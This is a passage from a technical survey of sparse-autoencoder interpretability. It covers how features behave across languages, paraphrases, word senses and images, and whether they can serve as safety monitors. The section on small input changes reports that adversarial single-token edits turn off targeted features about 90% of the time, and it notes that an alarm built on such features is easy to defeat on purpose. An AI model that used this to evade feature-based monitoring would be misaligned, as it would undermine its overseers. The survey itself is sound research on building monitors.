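Steering beyond a feature's natural range shows that its direction can produce an effect, but the model may not normally use the direction that way. A given strength may also be more extreme in one language than in another. One feature that Song and colleagues examined peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean, so setting it to twice its English peak would be 4.5 times its Korean peak. If the Korean output turned into nonsense at that strength, that would not show that the feature means something else in Korean. Testing several strengths in each language, and checking whether the text is still fluent at each one, makes it easier to detect when the steering is too strong.

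Ablation avoids extreme values, but it doesn't change the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained. If the concept is also present there, the model can still use it after the feature is removed. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes that newer kinds of SAE have not improved understanding of this part, which might be impossible to eliminate.

The unexplained part can also differ between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues measured how well Llama predicts text when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the real ones:

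$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

$L_{\text{normal}}$ is the model's usual loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the originals, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when all activations at that layer are set to zero. The SAE recovered 93% of the gap between $L_{\text{zero}}$ and $L_{\text{normal}}$ in English and French, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. An ablation may therefore have less effect in Chinese than in English because the SAE rebuilds Chinese activations less accurately, even if the model represents the concept the same way in both languages.

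The error, which is the part of an activation that the features do not explain, matters most when an intervention has no effect. In the layer study, the error was only 4% to 10% of the activation's length in Gemma but 45% to 74% in Llama, where the researchers could not use features to test the switch to English. Copying the whole activation includes the error, so it can show whether a null result comes from the choice of features or from a position that has little influence on the output. For Norwegian and Swedish, 50 features accounted for more than 90% of the direction that separates the two languages, yet changing the selected features had no clear effect. Copying the whole activation barely changed the language either, so the failure is weak evidence about the features.

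## The same concept in different contexts and prompts

Even within a single language, a feature may fire for a concept in some places and not in others, depending on the sentence, the word used, the position in the document or the kind of task. Karne's overlap of 0.63 between English sentences and their paraphrases suggests this.

### Sensitivity to similar texts

To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues had a language model write texts similar to those that activate a feature, without giving it the feature's label. In early trials, including the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

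Each example text contained only the token on which the feature fired and ten tokens on either side. The researchers kept a feature only if it had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still fired on 90% of the shortened examples. In the SAE with a million features, these rules removed 79% of the sampled features. The remaining features are probably the easiest to activate reliably.

Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often a feature fires (−0.06) and only weakly correlated with its interpretability score (0.24). Dictionary size mattered more. In Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Larger dictionaries also had less sensitive features in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared. At a fixed dictionary size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token.

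Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the opposite for some features of TopK SAEs. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the number of features that TopK keeps. They then measured sensitivity, which is how often a feature active on a text was also active on its paraphrase. For rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.65 at $k = 32$ to 0.50 at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made almost no difference, though the largest dictionary had only 12,288 features. Features that fire on at least half of activations were nearly always active on the paraphrase too.

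The cut-off seems to be the cause. As in the earlier worked example, a feature drops out when its score falls below a competing feature's. A larger $k$ moves the cut-off down to where many features have nearly equal scores. The scores of the last feature kept and the first one rejected differed by less than 0.01 in about 10% of cases at $k = 32$, and in 54% at $k = 128$. Active features closest to the cut-off were no longer active on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Many of these misses may reflect a tiny change in ranking more than a change in what the model represents.

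The disagreement about the number of active features may come partly from how the features are grouped. Raising $k$ makes features fire more often, so the "rare" group at $k = 128$ contains different features from the one at $k = 32$. The larger SAEs that Tian and colleagues studied also use JumpReLU, which doesn't fix the number of features that can be active at once.

### Absorption

Larger dictionaries contain more narrow features, which can cause absorption. For example, a feature for "short" can replace the "starts with S" feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and explained why training produces it.

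Suppose $u$ is the model's direction for "starts with S" and $v$ is its direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Because "short" starts with S, its activation is $u + v$, while the activation for another S word contains $u$ but not $v$. The table compares two SAEs, each with two features and no biases.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | $u$ and $v$ | $u$ and $u + v$ |
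| Encoder weights | $u$ and $v$ | $u - v$ and $v$ |
| Activity on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activity on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Rebuilt activation for "short" | $u + v$ | $u + v$ |
| Penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both SAEs rebuild every activation perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower penalty because it replaces two features of length 1 with one of length $\sqrt{2}$. If the penalty counts active features, as in JumpReLU SAEs, absorption halves it. Training therefore favours the SAE whose "starts with S" feature has an exception.

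Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a setting like this, and they reproduce it with artificial data. An SAE recovered all four concepts in the data when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only with another, the feature for the broader concept stopped firing wherever the narrower one was present.

In the "short" example, from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations to find the model's "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with this direction as the general feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the right first letter. Removing everything in the feature except its "starts with S" part made no significant difference. The model still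 represented and used the first letter of "short", but the SAE had assigned that information to the "short" feature instead of the general one.

The general feature's label doesn't show these exceptions, because an explainer that reads the texts on which the feature fires will write "words starting with S", which is correct for all of them. The exceptions depend on which narrow features the SAE has learned. A feature for requests about fraud could likewise fail to fire on a common scam that has its own feature. An alarm could monitor both features only if somebody had already found the narrow one.

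To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues computed

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the linear probe classifies correctly}}$$

A token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its first letter, none of the main features for that letter fires, and a single other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features per token. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share its role.

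The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already moved the spelling information to another token, so removing a feature from the original token has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, avoids this by comparing how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, which works at any layer. First letters are an unusual concept, though, so their absorption rate may not apply to concepts such as fraud. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

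Absorption also can't explain every miss. SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features with high specificity and low sensitivity, and SAEs with many active features showed the reverse. No SAE identified first letters as well as the linear probe.

### Words with several senses

A feature can also fail by staying active on a word when the word's meaning changes. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed a test for this, activating on the function name `bar` only when the function performed addition. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on ordinary words.

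They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half the pairs and different senses in the other half, as with "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". For each sentence, they recorded which feature was most active on the word. Ideally, the top feature would be the same when the sense is the same and different when it isn't. The SAEs they tested included three public ones, and the table gives the share of pairs for which each of these three produced the desired result.

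| Model | Same sense, same top feature | Different senses, different top features | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

Half of the pairs use a word in one sense and half use it in two, so always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. In Gemma, the top feature was the same for 74% of the pairs with one sense and 70% of the pairs with two, so it depended on the word and gave almost no information about the sense.

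Gemma's SAE may still represent word senses, because the test looks only at the most active feature, and a weaker one could separate the two uses of "space". Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may represent something unrelated to the word's meaning. When they did find separate features, the difference could be clear. The top feature for "space" in the astronaut sentence promotes "flight", "gravity" and "shuttle", while the one in the sentence about teeth promotes "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

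In SAEs that the researchers trained on GPT-2 small, different senses of a word were more likely to have different top features from about the sixth of the 12 layers onwards. This is plausible because a model needs the surrounding words to tell the senses apart, and attention adds information from those words layer by layer. The ReLU version did better than the JumpReLU and TopK versions, but it had about 531 active features per token, many times more than a typical SAE, so the ranking may not hold for SAEs in normal use.

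### Small changes to the input

Natural paraphrases show how features behave when nobody is trying to interfere with them, but someone who wants to avoid an alarm based on a feature will look for wordings that the feature misses. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for single-token changes that alter which features fire in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

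In Gemma-2-9B, such changes left only about 20% to 30% of the most active features in place. Attempts to turn off particular features succeeded about 90% of the time. Yet linear probes for broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful, still worked on the changed texts. The share of cases they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

The model's activations therefore still contained the broad property after the features had changed. However, this comparison favors the probes. The search was designed to disrupt the features, and one aimed at the probes might have disrupted those instead. The probes also had an easier task, since a prompt can stay harmful while many of its details change.

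Li and colleagues also replaced one word with a synonym, without searching for one that would disrupt the features. About 70% of the most active features stayed the same, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.54. This is lower than the 0.63 Karne found for whole paraphrases, but the two studies used different models and SAEs and measured activity at different tokens. The strongest features were much more stable, and none of those selected for the test stopped firing after a synonym replacement. An alarm based on a strongly active feature may therefore keep working after ordinary rewording and still be easy to defeat on purpose.

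The parts of a model that matter for a task can also vary between ordinary prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) estimated which parts of five models mattered most for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks that recurred in at least half the prompts typically made up 78% to 89% of the important ones for a single prompt. For individual neurons, the figure was about 4%. They report preliminary evidence that SAE-like features don't solve this problem. Some inconsistency between prompts may therefore come from the model itself, which doesn't necessarily use the same fine-grained parts each time.

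### Position in a text

Sensitivity may also depend on how much text comes before. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2025, Jermyn and Gurnee followed up an observation that longer English texts share a larger proportion of active features with their French translations. Claude might represent the content more fully as it processes more text, or longer texts might give more features a chance to fire for reasons unrelated to meaning.

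To decide between them, the note compared the first sentence of each paragraph with its translation, then did the same for the last sentence. Features usually overlapped more in the last sentences, even though these weren't longer on average. In unrelated English and French paragraphs, features overlapped less in the last sentences than in the first. So features seem to become more specific to a text's content and less dependent on its language as the text goes on. The note presents this as preliminary and shows the trends only as charts.

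Most of the paired-text evidence comes from isolated sentences. If the trend is general, features should miss fewer translations and paraphrases in the middle of a long document than they do in those tests. But an alarm also has to work on short requests, which provide little context.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar data

Researchers can test whether a feature follows an abstract concept by using it as a classifier on one kind of text and then trying it on another. A linear probe trained on the same data is the natural comparison. If both fail on the new data, the cause may be something other than the SAE.

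Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, did this for answerability: whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They searched a Gemma 2 SAE for features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages. Then they tried the best ones on four other datasets:

- similar questions about other passages
- yes-or-no questions about a passage
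- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a person who is either famous or unknown

On the original kind of question, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the linear probe about 90%. Results on other kinds of questions varied widely. In the later of the two layers tested, several features and the probe did well on the equations, and a few features matched the probe on the similar passage questions. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. On the questions about people, the probe did badly, but a few features did fairly well.

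The SAE contained good features for some of the datasets on which the chosen features failed, but searching on passage questions didn't find them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The SAE splitting answerability into several narrower features would explain these results. Answerability may also not be a single concept, since recognizing that an equation lacks a value may have little in common with not knowing who someone is.

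Harmful intent is closer to what a company would want to monitor. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect it in prompts unlike those used for training. They reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. SAEs sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

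Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported better results for SAEs on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For each text, they added up each feature's activity over all tokens, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier often beat a linear probe on the model's activations.

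The comparison favours the SAE, because its classifier used every token and the probe used only the last one. If an insult comes early in a text, the last token's activation may contain little trace of it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAEs at first looked promising for classifiers that use several tokens, but simple methods without SAEs then did about as well. The advantage Gallifant and colleagues found may therefore come from using every token rather than from the SAE features.

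Their classifiers trained on toxic English text also worked on Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, though they were moderately less accurate than classifiers trained in each language. The English-trained classifiers used all of the autoencoder's features, so this is evidence that some features respond to toxicity in several languages, but not that any particular one does.

### Training features to be steadier

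An ordinary SAE treats each activation separately, so nothing in its loss rewards a feature for staying active from one word to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, add such a reward. They reserve 20% of the features for content that should persist through a passage, such as its topic, and leave the other 80% free to follow details such as parts of speech. The reserved features must rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, and the rest fill in what is missing. The new part of the loss is

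$$L_{\text{steady}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{i}, z_{t-1}^{i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{i}, z_{t-1}^{j})}$$

plus a matching term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. Here $z_t^i$ lists the activity of the reserved features at token $t$ of text $i$, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $N$ is the number of texts in a training batch. The loss is low if a token's features resemble those of the previous token in the same text more than those of tokens in other texts.

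Suppose two texts have a similarity of 0.9 within each text and 0.1 between them. The loss is then about 0.37. If the similarity between them is also 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. The SAE therefore can't minimize the loss by keeping the same features active everywhere.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers trained on its features were much better at identifying a question's subject, and which question a token came from, than classifiers trained on features from two other recent types of SAE. The classifiers identified parts of speech about as well as before. In a sequence made of a passage from Newton, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita, the method's strongest features changed mainly at the boundaries between texts, whereas an ordinary SAE's changed with almost every token.

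Reconstruction reportedly remains competitive with that of other SAEs. But a feature that stays active throughout a passage is less useful for finding the word that triggered it. Training also rewards steadiness directly, so a steady feature is weaker evidence that the model itself represents the topic steadily. The same problem arose when Bogdanov and Huang trained SAEs to show more overlap between languages.

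The reward applies only to neighbouring tokens in one text, so it doesn't directly encourage a feature to fire on a paraphrase. To encourage this, Huang and colleagues added a loss that keeps the features active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

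### Holism about meaning

These results bear on the question in the philosophy of language of whether a word has its meaning by itself or through its relations to other words. Holists hold that an expression means what it does partly because of its relations to many or all of the other expressions in its language. This is a stronger claim than that a word's sense depends on the sentence around it.

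Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks which view fits how language models work. On the holistic reading, a word's meaning is captured by which other words have vectors near its own, not by its vector's exact position. Two models with different numbers of dimensions could then represent the same meaning if the word has the same neighbours in both. Grindrod doesn't assume that people's words must get their meaning in the same way.

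Grindrod considers what kind of thing SAE features are and concludes that they are compatible with holism, provided they are countable. The features seem to favour the opposing view because, if the activation for "king" is a sum of features for royalty, masculinity and leadership, the word's meaning might be built from a fixed stock of parts, without reference to other words.

Absorption gives some reason to doubt that features are independent parts. Whether the "starts with S" feature fires on "short" depends on whether the same dictionary has a feature for "short", so we can't tell what one feature covers without looking at the others. The number of features also depends on the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate features for words starting with a capital and a lower-case L, where another SAE might have a single feature for both. But both examples show how SAEs divide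 up activations, and a holist would still need to show that the model's own representations depend on one another in the same way.

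## Features learned from text, applied to images

Images are a harder test than translations or paraphrases of whether a feature responds to a concept rather than to particular words, because a photograph of a bridge contains no word for "bridge" in any language. In the simplest version of the test, researchers keep the language model and its text-trained SAE fixed. They feed the model image tokens, which a projector computes from image patches, and run the SAE on the activations at those positions. If text features apply to images, a few of them should be enough to reconstruct each activation, and their labels should fit the image.

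The SAE is trained only on text, so any match depends on where the projector places the image tokens. Researchers train the projector to help the model describe pictures and answer questions about them, which rewards image tokens the model can use, whether or not they resemble text activations. An SAE trained on text also has no image-specific features, so this test can't reveal a modality split, in which a concept has separate features for images and text.

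### Late alignment in Gemma

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B with a linear projector. They trained only the projector, first on 595,000 images with captions and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and questions. Gemma did not change, so its public SAEs could still be used.

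Each image became 256 image tokens. At every layer, the researchers computed the SAE's average squared error and the share $S$ of the dictionary that was active, using 5,000 examples:

$$S = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of image tokens, $n_i$ is the number of features active on token $i$, and $M$ is the number of features in the dictionary. If the dictionary has 16,384 features and an average of 82 are active on each token, $S$ is 0.005. A much higher value for images than for text suggests that the SAE is combining many features because none of them fits well.

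The third measure, the matching rate, used 1,000 examples. The researchers discarded features that fired on more than 5% of the images or on more than 0.5% of the text used to label the features. For each image, they took the three remaining features that fired most strongly anywhere in it and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture. The matching rate is the share of images for which GPT-4o found such a match. For comparison, the researchers repeated each measurement on text that stated the relevant content of the image.

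All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. The error and the number of active features fell, and the matching rate rose steeply. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens fit the model's text features poorly in early layers and well in middle-to-late ones.

The first two measures depend on the length of the activations as well as their direction. If an activation doubles in length and the SAE reconstructs it with the same relative error, the squared error is four times as large. Longer activations also push more features over their thresholds. Part of the early gap could therefore come from image-token activations being longer than text activations. The matching rate is less sensitive to length because it depends mainly on which features rank highest.

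### What a matching rate can show

The matching rate could be high by chance, because many labels fit many pictures. If each label independently had a 20% chance of fitting a random photograph, at least one of three would fit in $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of cases, even if the features had nothing to do with the image. To estimate this chance rate, researchers could show the judge the same labels with a different picture. The text comparison shows how high the rate can go when the content is given as words, not how high it would be by chance. Discarding features that fire on many images probably lowers the chance rate, but doesn't measure it.

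A high matching rate is also weak evidence about any single feature. Only one label in three has to fit, and the feature can fire on the wrong part of the image. The measure doesn't count how often a feature for dolphins fails to fire on a dolphin.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues came closer to such a count in an informal study on the Alignment Forum. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a model based on Gemma 2B. The model follows LLaVA, a common design that connects a vision encoder to a language model through a projector. The SAEs came from the original text-only Gemma. The researchers took 100 pictures per class, removed features that came up more than 1,000 times overall, and listed the most common remaining ones for each class. The table gives the label of the top feature and the number of pictures for which it came up.

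| Layer | Dolphins | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities and operations (62) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The labels fit better in deeper layers, as in the study by Venhoff and colleagues. But training this model also changed its language model, so some of the mismatch may come from using SAEs made for an earlier version.

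The second most common feature for clouds at layer 12 had a label about cloud computing and came up for 89 of the 100 pictures. This is unlikely to be an accident, though a judge would probably call it a mismatch. The feature may respond to the word "cloud" in any sense, and its label may describe only the word's most common use in the text. In an SAE made for the instruction-tuned model, a feature labeled 'The word "cloud" in various contexts' came up for 80 pictures. These features seem to connect the pictures to the word "cloud" more than to the concept.

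The counts are a rough guide to a feature's sensitivity but not to its specificity, because a feature could come up for 88 pictures of dolphins and 900 other pictures and still pass the filter.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the features, and it identified the classes almost as well as the vision encoder did. This shows that the SAE preserves much of the information in the image tokens, but not that the feature labels are right, because the classifier would work just as well if every dolphin image activated a feature labeled "recipes". Gallifant and colleagues reported promising but preliminary results from a similar test on PaliGemma 2, a Google model that takes images as input.

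### Training the alignment in

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the Gemma experiment with more models. They paired three vision encoders with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, again training only a linear projector. Both Gemma models showed late alignment, but Llama did not. At every layer of Llama, image tokens activated many features, the SAE reconstructed the tokens badly and the matching rate stayed low.

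They then trained new projectors with a method they call VISTA, which adds the SAE's error on image tokens to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{\ell \in K} \lVert \hat{x}^{\ell} - x^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the caption or answer, and $K$ is the set of layers where the new term applies, here the first five. The language model, its SAEs and the vision encoder stay fixed, so the projector can lower the new term only by producing image tokens that the text features can reconstruct.

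With this term, error and sparsity were the same for image tokens as for text from the first layer, in both Llama and Gemma. The matching rate roughly tripled on average in Gemma-2-2B with the encoder DINOv2, and Llama reached similar levels. The rate was 0.63 on images like those in the training data and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar kinds of image.

The researchers trained the projector to lower the error, so the low error is not evidence that text features apply to images without that training. It does show that a projector can achieve low SAE error and still let the model describe pictures. The matching rate is more informative because the added training term doesn't reward features whose labels fit the picture. Kravets and colleagues did not test mismatched pictures, so the rate of matches by chance is unknown. But a lenient judge would have raised the rate for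 both projectors, so leniency can't easily explain why it tripled.

VISTA's matching rate depends on alignment that researchers trained in, so a company that uses text features to monitor an ordinary image-capable model can't expect the same rate. It would have to train the projector with the added term or measure how well the features work without that term.

With DINOv2, adding the term lowered accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, from 43.5% to 42.1% in Gemma-2-2B but raised it from 41.0% to 51.6% in Llama. Without the term, Llama did worse than Gemma, which is a quarter of its size. Llama's ordinary projector may have been poor, which could also explain why its image tokens never aligned.

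### Removing and replacing objects

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether text features affect what the model says about a picture. They used 100 photographs in which the target object filled between 2% and 30% of the image. To remove a cat, they subtracted the direction of a "cat" feature from the image tokens that covered it. To replace it with a dog, they added the direction of a "dog" feature to the same tokens. A language model then scored each new description:

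- 0: the change failed.
- 1: the change worked, but the description included invented details.
- 2: the change worked without invented details.

The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-2B, without and then with the added term. The second column shows how often the image token that most strongly activated an object's feature was inside the box around that object.

| Vision encoder | Token on the object | Removal | Replacement |
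|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93% | 0.22, 1.43 | 0.06, 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20% | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.18 |

With DINOv2 and the added term, only four of 100 removals failed, but in 49 the model invented details. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there in a red scarf. The scores were still better than the best from SAEs trained on CLIP's own image vectors, which were 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement.

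The result depends heavily on the vision encoder. CLIP learns to match whole images with captions, and its patch vectors often carry information about other parts of the image. The "cat" feature may fire most strongly on a patch of wall, so changing the patches that cover the cat has little effect. With CLIP, the added term lowered both scores. Poor localization matters less for an alarm, which only needs the feature to fire somewhere in the image.

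The low scores without the added term are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers steered only Gemma's first three layers, where image tokens don't yet fit the text features, so the failures don't show what would happen at layer 18, where Venhoff and colleagues found good alignment. All conditions also used the same steering strength. If the added term shrank the image token vectors, which would reduce the squared error, the same step would have changed them proportionally more.

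In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) steered a later layer in models trained without such a term. They took the direction of a "red" feature from a text SAE for Gemma-2-9B. They then added it to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture at layer 20 of PaliGemma 2, which uses that language model. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely color word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate orange suggests that the direction blended with the color already there, since inserting the word "red" would not explain why orange came first.

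The effect on real tasks was smaller. When Gan and colleagues steered image tokens with averaged text features for spatial relations, accuracy on spatial questions rose from 76.0% to 78.7% in the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 but did not change in the 10-billion-parameter version. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.0% in Idefics3, which is based on Llama. So text features can have some effect on image tokens in a Llama-based model that was not trained to match an SAE.

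### How general late alignment is

The failure to align that Kravets and colleagues found in Llama doesn't seem to occur in every model built on it. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-MORE, which adds image input to Llama-3.1-8B. They started from public text SAEs and trained them further on activations from 50,000 questions about pictures. They trained one version only on image tokens, one only on text tokens and one on both. For each feature, they computed the cosine similarity between its directions before and after this training.

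Training on text tokens kept the features close to their original directions at every layer. Training on image tokens rotated them much more in early layers, while deeper features stayed closer to their original directions. This suggests that the early text features fit image tokens poorly before this training. The image version was trained on more tokens, but this was true at every layer, so it doesn't explain why the early layers changed most.

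This looks like late alignment in a Llama model, but the evidence is less direct than a matching rate. LLaVA-MORE's developers had also trained the language model on images, whereas Kravets and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

A model's training may also determine how early it can identify what a picture shows. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used linear probes to identify things in pictures from the model's activations at each layer. In LLaVA-style models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, but in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B they did well at every layer. Late identification makes it harder for a model to recall facts about a thing, because the MLPs that help with recall are in early layers, which have already run by then. A probe can use any direction in the activations, though, so its success in early layers doesn't show that the model's text features fire on the image.

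In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why text features seem to apply to images late in the model. They compared image tokens with text activations from several layers, taken from about three million captions. They then described each image token using the words with the most similar activations, such as "clocks" in a caption about a tower. GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five closest words fitted the picture for 68% of image tokens, averaged over 15 models and all layers.

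In nine of these models, the researchers had trained only the projector, as Venhoff and colleagues did. Most image tokens had a fitting description even in the earliest layers, but their closest matches were often text activations from layer 8 or 16. An SAE trained on text at layer 1 could therefore reconstruct an image token badly even if the token already represents a clock tower, because the token would be in the form that text takes several layers later. Applying the SAE from layer 8 or 16 to image tokens from the earliest layers would test this directly.

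In the Llama 3 versions, the closest matches came mostly from one fixed layer throughout the model. That would fit the poor results Kravets and colleagues got at most layers, because each SAE learned from text at its own layer, but it wouldn't explain why no layer gave a good result.

The 68% also needs a chance baseline, because words from photo captions, such as "wall" or "sky", fit many pictures. Two older methods scored only 32% and 24% with the same judge, but they often return word fragments that could hardly fit any picture.

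A November 2026 update found that in three of the models, a few text activations were the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. After the researchers rescaled each dimension separately to remove this effect, between about 50% and 80% of image tokens had a fitting description at every layer. The common matches had lowered the share of fitting descriptions, but they would have raised it if their words had suited most photographs.

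### Testing features with the wrong picture

Batra and colleagues used mismatched pictures to check individual features. They selected features that fired on images and whose directions had changed most during further training on text tokens, then kept those linked to spatial relations, unsafe requests or writing in images. They kept the question the same and replaced the picture with random noise, a plain gray image or a different picture. The table shows how much the features' average activity changed in PaliGemma 2.

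| Features for | Another picture | Gray image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7% | −8% | −13% |
| Unsafe requests | −4% | −22% | −9% |
| Writing in images | −17% | −37% | −29% |

The features do depend on the image, as the researchers conclude, but the spatial features kept 92% of their activity when the picture was blank, so most of their response came from the question. A label about spatial relations could therefore seem to fit a picture when the feature was mainly responding to the words "left of" in the question.

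Removing one of the top ten spatial features lowered accuracy on picture questions about the matching relation by an average of 12.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for random features. Accuracy on general questions about pictures barely changed. The researchers removed the features only at text tokens, so the result shows that the model uses them when it processes the question and answer. It doesn't show that the model uses them to represent the image.

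Some of the change in direction may also be noise. In PaliGemma 2, a feature counted as changed if its similarity to the original direction was below about 0.88. When the researchers repeated the training with another seed, the two versions of a feature had an average similarity of 0.93, and about 16% of features fell below 0.9. The ten spatial features were more stable, at 0.98.

### Comparison with Claude 3 Sonnet

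The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also came from a text-trained SAE and fired on photographs. Templeton and colleagues studied a middle layer, which fits later evidence that text features can apply to images in the middle and late layers. But Anthropic has not published the model's architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses a projector like LLaVA's or how much of the language model's training involved images. The match between text and images could have arisen without training designed to produce it, as in Gemma, or some part of the training could have encouraged it.

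The evidence is also more limited, since it comes from a few hand-picked photographs. Running the same SAE on many photographs of bridges, landmarks and unrelated scenes would show how often the feature fails to fire on the bridge and how often it fires on something else.

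## Features learned from images and text together

An SAE trained on both images and text can reveal whether the two have separate features for the same concept, which an SAE trained only on text can't. If photographs of a bridge and sentences about it produce similar activations, one feature can cover both. If the activations differ, the SAE may learn a separate feature for each.

### One dictionary inside a language model

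Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained such SAEs on LLaVA-Next 7B, a language model that receives image tokens from CLIP through a projector. They trained one SAE, with about 32,000 features, at each of five layers between 8 and 24, using the activations of both image and text tokens from 1.2 million captioned pictures.

Human raters then examined 25 random features per layer. For each feature, a rater described the image patches and the text on which it fired, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. Matches became more common in later layers, which fits the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues found with text-trained SAEs. The model's neurons showed the same trend, so it doesn't depend on the SAE. But with 25 features, an estimated match rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between layers could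 be due to chance.

These matches may also appear too late in the model to affect how it processes a picture. The researchers steered the image tokens from one kind of object towards another, using the average difference between pictures of the two. This worked best in the earlier layers. After layer 12, setting all image tokens to zero barely changed how coherent the model's descriptions were. A coherent description can still be wrong, but both results suggest that LLaVA-Next has extracted most of the information it uses from the image tokens by the middle layers.

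Steering the image tokens with directions derived from the objects' names worked no better than steering with random directions. Gan and colleagues, however, used a text feature to change the color that PaliGemma 2 reported, so the failure may be specific to LLaVA-Next or to the method used to derive the directions.

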